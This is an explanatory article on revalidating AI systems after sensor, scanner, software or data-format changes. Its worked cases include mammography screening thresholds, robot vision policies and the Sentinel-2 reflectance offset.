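# Revalidating AI systems when the deployment sensor or interface changes

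## What test results assume about a model's inputs

Revalidation means gathering enough new evidence to show that a changed AI system still meets its safety and performance requirements. A system can change even when its model doesn't, because every model receives its data through an interface. The interface is everything between the world and the model: cameras and scanners, the software that processes their signals, the code that turns text into numbers, and the tools the model can call. Developers test one configuration, meaning an exact combination of model, interface and settings, but hospitals, carmakers and software firms later replace parts of it, often for reasons unrelated to the model.

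Suppose a packing plant uses a model to sort pears by ripeness using photographs, and the model got 3% of them wrong in testing. The plant then buys a new camera that makes every picture a little brighter. The pears and the model haven't changed, but the model uses bright skin as one sign of ripeness, so it now classifies some unripe pears as ripe. The test report still lists a 3% error rate, which was measured with the old camera.

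Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RawVLA*, measured an effect of this kind on simulated robot arms. They tested six trained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, changing only the image processing and keeping the scene, task and robot's state fixed. Each stop of added exposure doubles the light. PI-0.5 completed 97% of its tasks at the default exposure, 94% at two stops brighter, 34% at three and 5% at four. PI-0, a related model, completed 92% at the default exposure and 52% at three stops brighter. A buyer who compared only their default scores would have picked PI-0.5, the worse model for a bright camera.

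Real cameras also cause large losses in accuracy. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) ran twelve unchanged image classifiers on photographs that a physical camera took of images on a screen. Average accuracy was 90.7% on the original files and 59.8% on the photographs taken with automatic exposure. Choosing the best of 27 manual settings for each picture after the fact would have given 95.4%. That figure is inflated because each picture gets 27 chances, but it suggests that much of the loss came from the camera's settings and little from the models.

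A small amount of notation makes the problem exact. Let z be the scene, g the interface and x = g(z) the input that reaches the model f. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, set up medical images in the same way: z is the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and x is an imperfect measurement of it. A test takes n cases with known right answers y and averages a loss L, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

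R(f, g) = [L(f(g(z₁)), y₁) + … + L(f(g(zₙ)), yₙ)] / n

Every term includes the interface g. If a new interface g′ replaces it, the quantity of interest becomes R(f, g′), which nobody has measured. The old number is still correct for the system that used g, but that system is no longer in use.

Replacing g with g′ can change the loss only on cases where the output changes, that is, where f(g′(z)) differs from f(g(z)). With right-or-wrong scoring, the error rate therefore cannot move by more than the share of cases whose answers change. If 2% of answers differ, an error rate of 3% cannot rise above 5%. Measuring the share of changed answers requires a paired test, which runs the same cases through both interfaces. An unchanged error rate does not show that the answers stayed the same, because a 3% error rate before and after may consist of entirely different errors, made on different people.

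### Scores and thresholds

Many models output a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. A decision threshold turns the score into an action. For example, a clinic might recall every patient who scores at or above 0.5. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The operating point is the combination of sensitivity and specificity that a chosen threshold produces. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the condition. AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It depends only on how the model ranks cases, not on the threshold.

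The table describes an invented clinic that screens 1,000 people. Its starting sensitivity and specificity come from an example in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023).

| | Old interface | New interface, same people | Old interface, different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Decision threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| People with the condition whom the model flags | 90 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 180 of 200 |
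| People without it whom the model clears | 720 of 900 | 540 of 900 | 640 of 800 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 97% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| People recalled | 270 | 457 | 340 |
| Share of recalled people who have the condition | 33% | 21% | 53% |

In the middle column, the new interface raises all the scores without changing their order, so AUC stays the same. Because the threshold also stays the same, many more healthy people now score above it. The clinic finds seven more true cases but also recalls 180 more healthy people.

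Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give a starker example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. Clinicians often recommend a 10% threshold for ADNEX, which accepts up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. If an interface doubled every score, that threshold would correspond to a real risk of 5%, and the accepted number of operations on benign tumours would rise to as many as nineteen without anyone having decided to change it.

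Such shifts occur in practice. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, name replacement scanners and updated image-processing software as causes, with breast screening as their main case. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), a paper on models for microscope slides, cites a controlled study in which different devices digitised the same slides. AUC remained largely stable, but calibration, the match between a score and the observed frequency of disease, varied with the scanner. A report that gives only AUC therefore omits calibration, the measure most exposed to a change of interface.

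### A changed picture or a changed patient

The last column of the table shows results for the old scanner on a different group of people, twice as many of whom have the condition. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the share of recalled people who have the condition rises from 33% to 53%.

Castro and colleagues classify these events by which link in the chain has changed. In an acquisition shift, the same anatomy produces a different image because g has become g′. In a population shift, the anatomy differs, perhaps because the patients are older, and in a prevalence shift, the disease is more or less common. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) likewise describes acquisition shift as a change in the mapping from a hidden variable z to the image. These shifts can occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a tumour model trained on high-resolution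 3-tesla MRI scans of mostly older patients, then used in a clinic with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines and a different mix of ages.

A change in the mix of cases can cause harm even when the interface stays the same. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) shows across 30 medical classification tasks that a change in prevalence alone can disrupt calibration, decision rules and reported scores. With sensitivity fixed at 90% and specificity at 80%, a negative result is correct 89% of the time when prevalence is 50%, but only 47% of the time when prevalence is 90%.

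If a clinic knows only that its recalls rose from 270 to 457, the cause could equally be a new scanner or a prevalence of about 37% on the old one. The two causes need different remedies. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that correcting for prevalence can badly damage calibration when the real cause lies in the images. Their method estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resamples the old reference cases to match it, and compares the images again. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed, because of either a different scanner or a different kind of patient.

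Which signal is better to monitor depends on the type of change. With 250 mammography exams, comparing model outputs detected 25% of the changes in the mix of scanners. Comparing image features detected at least 80%, unless the network that extracted the features was untrained. Comparing outputs worked better for detecting changes in prevalence.

### Four kinds of interface change

Interface changes differ in how much of the old input they preserve.

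A **reversible re-encoding** carries the same information in another form, as when a thermometer reads in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius and 37 becomes 98.6. The new input is g′(z) = h(g(z)), where h is a reversible conversion. Although no information is lost, a model fitted to Celsius readings will treat a healthy patient's 98.6 as degrees Celsius. The change is harmless only if something reverses it before the data reach the model. A converter placed in front of the model gives f(h⁻¹(g′(z))) = f(g(z)) for every z, so every earlier result still holds exactly. The converter is a new part of the interface, but it is easy to test by encoding old inputs, converting them back and checking that they are identical to the originals.

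A converter can undo added brightness only if no pixel has reached its maximum. Three stops multiply the light by eight, so everything above an eighth of the maximum turns the same white, and no converter can recover the lost differences. Darkening by one stop loses very little, but one policy in the tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-OFT, fell from 98% to 17%. The same policy scored about 16 or 17% under several other mild alterations, including slight noise and colour shifts, so the cause may be a step shared by all the altered pipelines rather than the darkening itself.

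When a model receives the **same signal from a different source**, a new instrument measures the same thing as the old one. Two brands of bathroom scale both report weight, for example, but their readings differ by an offset and a little noise, so no exact formula converts one to the other. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that changing the scanner lowered performance in eleven of fourteen combinations of dataset, task and scanner. Losses were worst for MRI, moderate for X-ray and minimal for CT, perhaps because the appearance of a CT image depends less on settings that vary between machines. A small loss with one type of scanner is therefore weak evidence that the loss will be small with another.

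A model's internal representation of a microscope slide can change with the scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* uses a public collection in which seven scanners imaged the same tissue sections. The test took a small patch from one scanner and compared the model's internal representations to find the same patch from another scanner among 256 candidates. Seven existing models succeeded between 75% and 98% of the time, so the weakest matched a quarter of the patches to the wrong tissue. Extra training on matched images raised all seven to about 99%, even on scanner and stain combinations absent from that training, though the test used the same tissue locations as the training.

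With **information removed**, two different scenes can give the same input, and no model can tell them apart. For example, red and green roads on a colour map can come out the same grey in a black-and-white photocopy. Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, simulated thicker slices in lung CT scans by averaging neighbouring slices. An unchanged model found 57 of 126 nodules in the original scans and 33 at a slice thickness of 5 mm. With added noise, which imitates a lower radiation dose, it found only four or five fewer nodules than in the original scans.

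Soliman found that the 5 mm scans had lower sensitivity at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and concludes that the choice of threshold does not explain the loss. This does not quite follow, because sensitivity would also fall at every threshold if thicker slices merely lowered every score, and a lower threshold would then repair it. Testing this requires a comparison at equal numbers of false alarms, but Soliman measured only sensitivity, on 21 scans. The physical argument, that averaging blends a small nodule into the tissue above and below it, is stronger.

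With the last kind, **information or abilities added**, earlier tests may still be relevant to the old task, but they don't cover the model's new abilities or its use of the new information. For example, tests of a model that only drafted letters don't cover the purchases it can make once it has a company credit card. The addition can also change performance on the old task, since the model now responds to the old and new inputs together. If the model can act through tools, its outputs also change the next scene z, and an average over separate cases leaves out this effect.

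A single replacement often involves several kinds of change. A new scanner may use a different detector, store its files in another format and produce thicker slices. Of these changes, only the file format can be corrected exactly.

### Accuracy, safe behaviour and safeguards

An evaluation may support a claim about accuracy, meaning how often the outputs are right on typical cases. It may support a claim about safe behaviour, such as avoiding harmful actions even in rare or hostile situations. Or it may support a claim about safeguards, the filters, alarms and human checks around the model that should catch a failure. These claims rest on different cases and sometimes on different parts of the interface, so a change can invalidate one without affecting another.

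If an interface change alters 2% of a model's answers, accuracy can move by at most two percentage points, which many users would accept. But a dangerous action that used to occur once in 10,000 cases could now occur up to 201 times in 10,000. Accuracy is an even poorer measure of the change in risk when the new interface adds abilities. A language model that gains access to a payment system may answer factual questions as well as before, but a fraudulent request that once produced only text can now move money.

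Many safeguards depend on a model's scores, so they can fail even when its accuracy holds. Suppose a clinic sends every case with a confidence below 0.9 to a doctor. A new scanner that inflates confidence may leave the diagnoses unchanged but keep doubtful cases from reaching the doctor. After the extra training on microscope slides, classification of small patches generally improved but calibration got worse for several models, although in that case the model changed, not the interface. Alarms for unfamiliar inputs are not a reliable substitute. Baek and colleagues tested four published detectors on photographs taken with varied camera settings, and the detectors' scores for correctly classified pictures overlapped with their scores for misclassified ones.

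Conversely, a sensor change can invalidate an accuracy claim and leave safety test results valid. For example, a robot arm may have a force limit that uses motor readings and not camera images. If a new camera produces brighter images that make the arm miss most of its grasps, the accuracy claim no longer holds, but the earlier tests of the force limit still apply, provided they covered the clumsy movements the arm now makes.

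## A software upgrade on mammography machines

In the invented clinic, a new interface raised every score, left the AUC unchanged and led to many more healthy people being sent for tests. Something very similar happened with breast screening data from Aberdeen, Scotland. British screening services invite women aged about 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two people read each set of images, and a third usually settles disagreements. If the images look suspicious, the service recalls the woman for further tests.

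Researchers tested whether Mia, a commercial model made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, would work at a site where nobody had tried it. The study, published in 2023, used the mammograms of 55,916 women who attended between April 2016 and March 2019. It was retrospective, so Mia's output affected nobody's care. Kheiron ran the model without seeing the diagnoses, and independent data scientists analysed the results.

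Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1, and it flagged women for recall if they scored at or above Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117. The scores ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95. At that threshold, Mia flagged 438 of the 450 cancers that screening had found, along with 26,233 other women. It would have recalled 47.7% of the women screened, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

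The site's five machines were all Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, and had calibrated it on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia. It had not evaluated Mia on the Selenia Dimensions.

### A jump at each machine

Kheiron then used part of the Aberdeen data, this time with diagnoses, to set a threshold of 0.2938 for the site. When the researchers plotted each machine's monthly recall rate at this threshold, they found a jump on four of the five machines, on different dates. To find the cause, they read the header of each image file, which lists the machine, its settings and its software version. The jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept version 1.7 throughout.

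Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% with version 1.7 and from 23.8% to 38.6% with version 1.8, although Mia did not change during the study.

The different dates are good evidence that the upgrade was the cause, because a change in the local population is unlikely to have coincided with the upgrade on each machine. The human readers provide a second check, because their recall rate should also have risen if cancer had become much more common. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, and the first reader's sensitivity and specificity both rose slightly. However, nobody processed the same X-ray exposures with both versions, so the share of women whose result the upgrade changed is unknown. The upgrade also included several enhancements that could alter the images, and the study could not show which one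 affected Mia.

The upgrade explains only part of the 47.7%, because the preset threshold was already badly wrong for these machines. Only 10,256 of the 55,916 screens came after the upgrade. Even if the threshold flagged all of them, it must also have flagged at least 16,415 (36%) of the 45,660 earlier screens.

The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting*, describes this case as a site already using the AI when an upgrade tripled the recall rate to nearly 50%. This account merges two findings. The preset threshold gave a recall rate of 47.7% across both software versions, and the tripling occurred at the later, site-specific threshold. A hospital that relied on this account might assume that a maker's threshold is safe until the first upgrade. The guidance also credits the recalibrated system with high sensitivity for interval cancers, which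 are found between screening rounds after a mammogram that readers had cleared. Mia flagged 47 of 138 of these, or 34%, which is not high sensitivity, though it would be a useful addition to human reading.

### A threshold for each software version

Kheiron next set one threshold for each version, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. The screens after the upgrade included only 66 cancers, so the researchers supplied 35 more positive cases from one upgraded machine to make the second threshold less sensitive to chance. The table gives the results for the 45,444 screens not used to set the thresholds.

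| | Preset threshold | Version-specific thresholds | Human first reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, of 303 | 298 | 277 | 261 |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| Women flagged | 21,929 | 5,896 | 2,446 |
| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |

The new thresholds flagged 16,033 fewer women and missed 21 more cancers, or about 760 avoided recalls for each extra cancer missed. Doctors and screening services have to judge whether that trade-off is acceptable, because calibration cannot determine this. Mia still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader, though it also flagged 16 more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviewed six studies in which AI raised recall rates in some programmes and lowered them in others, apparently because of local choices about the threshold and how staff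 resolved disagreements, not because of the algorithm.

Setting thresholds from diagnoses is slow because interval cancers can take up to three years to appear. By 2023, the Aberdeen service was using version 1.10. If a service waits for complete diagnoses, its software may have changed by the time it can calibrate the threshold.

### Matching scores without diagnoses

Unsupervised Prediction Alignment is a way to avoid the wait. Roschewitz and colleagues, whose team included Kheiron staff, proposed it in 2023 for new scanners and software upgrades. It needs images from the new interface but no diagnoses. The idea is that if the women are the same as before, the top 10% of scores should identify the same sort of women as before, whatever the scores happen to be. Each score is therefore replaced by the old score of the same rank:

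new score = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(score))

F_new(score) is the share of women on the new interface who score at or below the given value. F_ref⁻¹ works in the opposite direction on the old interface: given a share, it returns the score that this share of women fall at or below. The method has three steps:

1. Collect scores from a reference set (old interface) and an alignment set (new interface), and work out both cumulative distributions.
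2. Match equal shares in the two distributions, and join the matched points with straight lines.
3. Pass every later score from the new interface through the resulting conversion before applying the old threshold.

Suppose the two sets of scores look like this:

| Share of women at or below the score | Score with old software | Score with new software |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.14 | 0.30 |
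| 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.66 |

With a threshold of 0.30, the clinic recalled 10% of women before the upgrade and recalls 30% after it. A woman who scores 0.40 with the new software is halfway between 0.30 and 0.50, so about 80% of women score at or below her score. On the old software, the 80% point lies halfway between 0.14 and 0.30, so her converted score is 0.22 and the clinic does not recall her. A woman who scores 0.50 gets a converted score of 0.30, which is at the threshold.

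The clinic could get the same recalls by raising its threshold to 0.50, but alignment also corrects the scores themselves, which matters if doctors read them as levels of risk. On one new scanner, alignment reduced the average gap between scores and observed frequencies from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the reference scanner.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained their own cancer model and chose a threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on a Hologic scanner. They then applied the model to images from three other makes of scanner. The results below use Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

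| New scanner | Country | Youden's index before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE Healthcare | UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The index rose by a large amount only on the Giotto scanner. It fell very slightly on the other two, but alignment largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity, which had drifted. Alignment returns the operating point to where the developers set it, which is not always where the index is highest.

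About 250 cases from the new scanner, or 1,000 images, were enough to restore the balance, and results were close to their best with 500 cases. In Aberdeen, 250 women would include about two with a cancer that screening detects. Two cancers are too few to set a threshold, but alignment uses every woman's score and doesn't require any diagnoses. It also needs about 1,000 reference cases, which the developer normally has from the original validation.

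The team also simulated a software upgrade by sharpening the images from the Hologic scanner. The balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted at once, and alignment soon corrected it. The simulation based each week's conversion on images from the previous two weeks, so in the first week after an upgrade the conversion would still rely entirely on images from the old software, unless staff knew the upgrade date and restarted the collection. The simulation also changed only sharpness, while the Aberdeen upgrade may have changed several image properties.

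Alignment never changes the order of the scores, so it doesn't change AUC. If a new interface makes cancers harder to tell from healthy tissue, alignment will restore the old recall rate and hide the loss.

### When the patients change as well

The method assumes that prevalence is roughly the same on both interfaces. When prevalence doubled at the invented clinic with no change of scanner, recalls rose from 270 to 340, including 180 of the 200 people who had the condition. Alignment would bring the total back to 270, as if a fault in the scanner had caused the extra recalls. If the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, the clinic would then find 168 of the 200 instead of 180. Sensitivity would fall from 90% to 84%, and the recall rate, the only figure that might have revealed the change, would look normal.

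In breast screening, a change in prevalence does less damage because cancer is rare. If the number of cancers doubled from 8 to 16 per 1,000 women, Mia would flag at most 8 more women per 1,000, compared with the 130 it already flagged in Aberdeen. In the scanner tests, alignment worked even though 2.5% of the reference images were positive and only 1.8% to 1.9% of the others were. Changes among healthy women, such as a service seeing more women with dense breasts, could matter more because nearly all the scores come from healthy women.

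Roschewitz and colleagues recommend resampling the reference cases if the new prevalence is known. If the cause of a shift is unclear, they recommend investigating it before applying automatic correction.

Roschewitz and colleagues later developed a method that could help with that investigation. It is meant to distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in the images, and they tested it on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. With 500 images, it correctly identified 85% of prevalence changes on average. It correctly identified an average of 89% of changes in scanner or image source, using 500 images or, for mammography, 250 exams. When scanner and prevalence changed together, it identified both changes in 79% of the mammography trials with 1,000 images.

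These figures may not apply to cancer screening. The mammography model in the tests sorted breasts into four classes of density, and 250 exams contain far more information about density than about cancer. The scanner changes also rarely shifted that model's outputs much, whereas the Aberdeen upgrade shifted Mia's a great deal. Because the method estimates prevalence from the outputs, inflated scores could cause it to detect a false rise in prevalence along with the change in the images.

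Better statistics can reduce this difficulty but not remove it. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that nobody can work out a model's performance from unlabelled data without assuming something about the kind of shift. Its method, MOVAL, estimates performance from several measures of the model's confidence. If the estimates from those measures differ widely, the shift may be more severe than a change in image capture.

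Besides the model's output, the Aberdeen researchers had the software version of every image, recorded in its header, and human readers' assessments of the same women. A service that keeps both records can often find the cause of a jump without statistically separating the scores.

### Recalibration during routine screening

In a real service, several causes can act at once. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated a Google model first on past mammograms from 115,973 women and then on 9,266 new cases at twelve London sites, where the model ran in the background and did not influence care.

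Google's model gave essentially consistent results on past mammograms from Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. Within Hologic, however, the recall rate was 6.3% on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% on the Selenia Dimensions. Different women were screened on the two machines, so the machine may not explain the whole gap. But Mia, another company's model, had also produced excess recalls on the Dimensions after being calibrated on the Lorad Selenia. A comparison by manufacturer alone would have missed the difference in Google's results.

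Kelly and colleagues set the initial thresholds for the London sites using historical data, mostly from about 2016. After two weeks, the model's recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers. The team had aimed for a gap of no more than two percentage points, so it raised the thresholds. In the following weeks, the first readers' recall rate was 4.7% at both services. The model's was 6.7% at the first service, which met the target, and 10.0% at the second, which did not.

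AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the problem was again mainly the threshold. Kelly and colleagues name newer machines as one cause. Human readers had also become more specific since the historical data was collected, and the share of women with cancer differed between the two periods of the trial. Matching a recall rate is a crude alignment that fits only one point of the score distribution. It has the same weakness, because a real rise in cancer would look like an error to correct. The human recall rate helps because it responds to changes in the women screened, but it also changes when readers change their habits.

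Aberdeen later used Mia live, in a study reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). Because of the earlier result, the site paused all hardware and software changes to its machines during the study. Kheiron advised a recalibration before the start, but time and governance constraints prevented it, so the team used thresholds from the earlier Aberdeen data. The threefold jump did not recur. Mia flagged 14.6% of 10,889 women, compared with 13.0% in the retrospective study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or the machines' newer software explains the difference. Mia had also moved from version 2 to version 3, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the machines.

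The site's way of using Mia also limited the harm that a low threshold could do. Senior readers reviewed every case that Mia flagged but the ordinary readers had not recalled. They looked at 1,345 such cases, mostly for half a minute or less, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. Excess flags therefore add reading time, but they lead to an unnecessary recall only if a senior reader also decides to recall the woman. This arrangement does not protect against scores that are too low, because a missing flag does not trigger a review.

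### Changes that a new threshold may not repair

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial model called ProFound AI on 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three types of machine. The model scores each case from 0 to 100. The median was 10 on the Siemens machine, 8 on the GE and 3 on the Philips. The Philips scores were still about ten points lower on average after adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women, which suggests that the machine made the scores too low.

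With a single threshold of 23, the model flagged 18.6% of all cases but missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on the Philips machine. It flagged only 5.0% of the Philips cases, so no surge in recalls would have revealed the problem. Separate thresholds of 16 for Philips, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens cut the overall flagged share to 12.7%, but the model still missed 8 of the 33 Philips cancers.

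Blum and colleagues conclude that some machines may need a retrained model or no model at all. They suspect that the model had seen too few Philips images, since its training set came mostly from the other manufacturers. The evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because the Philips threshold gave a lower sensitivity than the others but also a higher specificity, 92.0% against 87.6% for Siemens and 83.1% for GE. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% for Philips, 87.7% for Siemens and 86.8% for GE, with wide margins of error. Some cancers may therefore have been missed because of the chosen threshold, and a lower one could catch more of them but would produce more flags. The team also chose and tested its thresholds on the same data, which makes all of them look somewhat better than they would on new cases.

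An upgrade clearly changed the ranking of cases in a study of ultrasound elastography, which measures the stiffness of a breast lump from the speed of a wave travelling through it. Cancers tend to be stiffer. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, trained several models on 1,288 patients measured with the original software, then tested the models on 385 others whose lumps a doctor had measured with both versions. The test was paired, so differences between patients cannot explain the results. The average speed in the first measurement rose from 2.95 metres per second with the original software to 4.80 with the update.

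| Model | AUC with original software | AUC with updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS (a curve built from straight pieces) | 0.894 | 0.847 |

Two models improved without retraining, probably because the new software measures a wider range of speeds and separates benign from malignant lumps better. The third got worse, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the two improvements. A fourth model, a support vector machine, failed the calibration check. Logistic regression and MARS had looked almost equally good on the original software, so a buyer could not have predicted from those results which would perform well after the upgrade. Cai and colleagues think logistic regression's simple structure helped it. Alternatively, the models may behave differently on speeds above those common in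 their training data.

Cai and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which counts the cancers found and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. With the updated software, logistic regression had a higher net benefit at most risk thresholds between 0.19 and 0.89, but not below 0.19. Its higher AUC would therefore not have helped a doctor who orders a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer.

When a model reports measurements instead of a score, there may be no single threshold to adjust. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hospital that updated its AI software for measuring lung nodules on CT scans without changing the scanner. Staff compared the two versions' results on the same scans and found that they disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured size differed enough to change the follow-up. To learn which version was right, the hospital would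 have needed radiologists to measure the nodules themselves.

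## New satellites and new spectral bands

Space agencies usually publish the changes they make to their data, and they measure how a new instrument differs from an old one. This makes it easier to tell which changes leave earlier test results valid than it was in Aberdeen, where nobody could say exactly how the software upgrade had altered the mammograms.

A satellite camera divides light into bands, each a range of wavelengths that the instrument records as one channel. A phone camera has three, for red, green and blue. The Sentinel-2 satellites of the European Space Agency (ESA) have thirteen, several of them in the infrared. Models use satellite images to map crops, forests, floods and buildings.

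### An offset in every pixel

ESA stores each pixel's reflectance, the share of incoming sunlight that comes back up to the satellite, as a whole number. It multiplies the reflectance by 10,000, so 0.3 becomes 3,000. On 25 January 2022, ESA introduced version 04.00 of its processing software, which adds 1,000 to every stored value, so the same patch of ground now gives 4,000. ESA's *Level-1C Algorithm* explains that the offset avoids cutting off negative values, which can occur over very dark surfaces and which the old format could not store.

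ESA's *Data Quality Report* (2024) confirms that the offset applies to all bands and that later software versions kept it. It also gives the formula for recovering the reflectance:

reflectance = (stored value − 1,000) / 10,000

A program that skips the subtraction can go badly wrong. Many vegetation maps use an index calculated from the near-infrared (NIR) and red bands:

index = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

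Healthy leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly and absorb red light, so dense vegetation has a high index. If a crop pixel has a near-infrared value of 3,000 and a red value of 500, its index is 2,500 / 3,500, or 0.71. With the new software, the values are 4,000 and 1,500, and a program that ignores the offset calculates 2,500 / 5,500, or 0.45. The offset cancels out in the difference but adds 2,000 to the sum. The table shows two more invented pixels.

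| | Old values (NIR, red) | Index | New values (NIR, red) | Index if the offset is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 3,000, 500 | 0.71 | 4,000, 1,500 | 0.45 |
| Dark forest | 1,500, 200 | 0.76 | 2,500, 1,200 | 0.35 |
| Bare soil | 3,600, 2,600 | 0.16 | 4,600, 3,600 | 0.12 |

The forest used to have a higher index than the crop and now has a lower one, because the offset matters more for dark pixels. In one respect, this error is worse than the one in Aberdeen, where new thresholds brought the recall rate back down. If a program separated these two pixels with a threshold of 0.74, no new threshold will have the forest above it and the crop below it.

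Subtracting 1,000 from each value before the image reaches the model gives 3,000 and 500 again. Because the re-encoding is reversible, the model receives the same numbers as before. The old evidence therefore applies again without new labels or retraining, and only the converter needs testing.

That test is worth doing because even this converter can cause problems. Microsoft, which runs the Planetary Computer archive of environmental data, warns that a model trained on the old images will give incorrect results on unadjusted new ones. Its conversion code first raises every value below 1,000 to 1,000, then subtracts 1,000. The first step deliberately discards negative reflectances because the old files did not contain them either. But the conversion also sets the darkest pixels to 0, which ESA reserves for missing data. In the old format, valid pixels started at 1. A program that skips missing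 pixels might therefore also skip some deep shadows or dark water.

Another pitfall is subtracting the offset twice. In *Offset applying on Element84 products*, a GitHub discussion, a user points out that one distributor had already removed the offset from some images and asks whether a program was removing it again. A second subtraction would turn the crop's 3,000 and 500 into 2,000 and −500, giving an index of 1.67. Real reflectances cannot give an index above 1, so someone would probably notice. If the code first raises values below 1,000 to 1,000, the subtraction gives 2,000 and 0, and the index is exactly 1, which could be mistaken for very dense vegetation.

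A program should read the offset from each product's metadata, where ESA records it. An image's date doesn't reliably show whether it has the offset, because ESA has reprocessed its older images with newer software.

Subtracting 1,000 reverses the offset introduced in January 2022, but not the other changes made then. From the same day, ESA adjusted the brightness of Sentinel-2B images to align them with Sentinel-2A's, so a cautious user would still compare a model's outputs on Sentinel-2B images. The announcement *mind the upcoming Sentinel-2 L1C/L2A product format changes* also lists a new file format for the image-quality layers. A program that can no longer read those layers may accept pixels it used to reject, even if every reflectance is correct.

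ESA initially gave users less than a month to prepare for these changes. According to *Turbulences ahead for Sentinel-2 users* (2021), a post from the French research laboratory CESBIO, ESA published the details in late September 2021 and planned to make the switch on 26 October. Copernicus Australasia's *Sentinel-2 product upgrade* warned of a high risk to users' processing and the products they made from the images. ESA postponed the change to give users more time to adapt and released sample files so that they could test their software beforehand.

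### Two satellites over the same ground

Landsat 8 and its successor, Landsat 9, have nearly identical cameras, but no formula converts Landsat 8 images exactly into Landsat 9 images, so engineers had to measure the difference. The satellites normally photograph a place at different times, and the weather, sunlight and plants may change in between. A difference between two images could therefore come from those changes or from the cameras.

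Landsat 9 launched on 27 September 2021 and passed beneath Landsat 8 on the way to its final orbit. In November, both satellites photographed the same ground almost simultaneously. The US Geological Survey's (USGS) *Landsat 9 Underfly with Landsat 8 Illustration* reports 2,396 images between 12 and 16 November, with complete overlap on the 14th. Teams on the ground took their own measurements at the same time, because the two sensors could agree with each other and both be wrong. In USGS's *Rare Landsat Underfly Mobilizes Cal/Val Experts Globally*, project manager Cody Anderson calls the underfly the only such opportunity the two missions will have.

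Uncertainty remained from three sources, because pixels from the two images might not line up, the matching bands might cover slightly different wavelengths, and the satellites viewed the ground from slightly different angles. USGS's *How Do You Landsat Overfly* reports that misalignment had a negligible effect and that wavelength differences had a minimal one, except in the green band over vegetation. With all three sources accounted for, the reflectance comparison may be accurate to about 0.5%.

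An error of that size has little effect on a simple calculation. If the crop's near-infrared value were 0.5% too low and its red value 0.5% too high, its vegetation index would fall from 0.714 to 0.712. A map that classifies pixels by this index would change only where the index was within a few thousandths of the threshold. For such a map, agreement between the instruments is strong evidence that the old results still hold.

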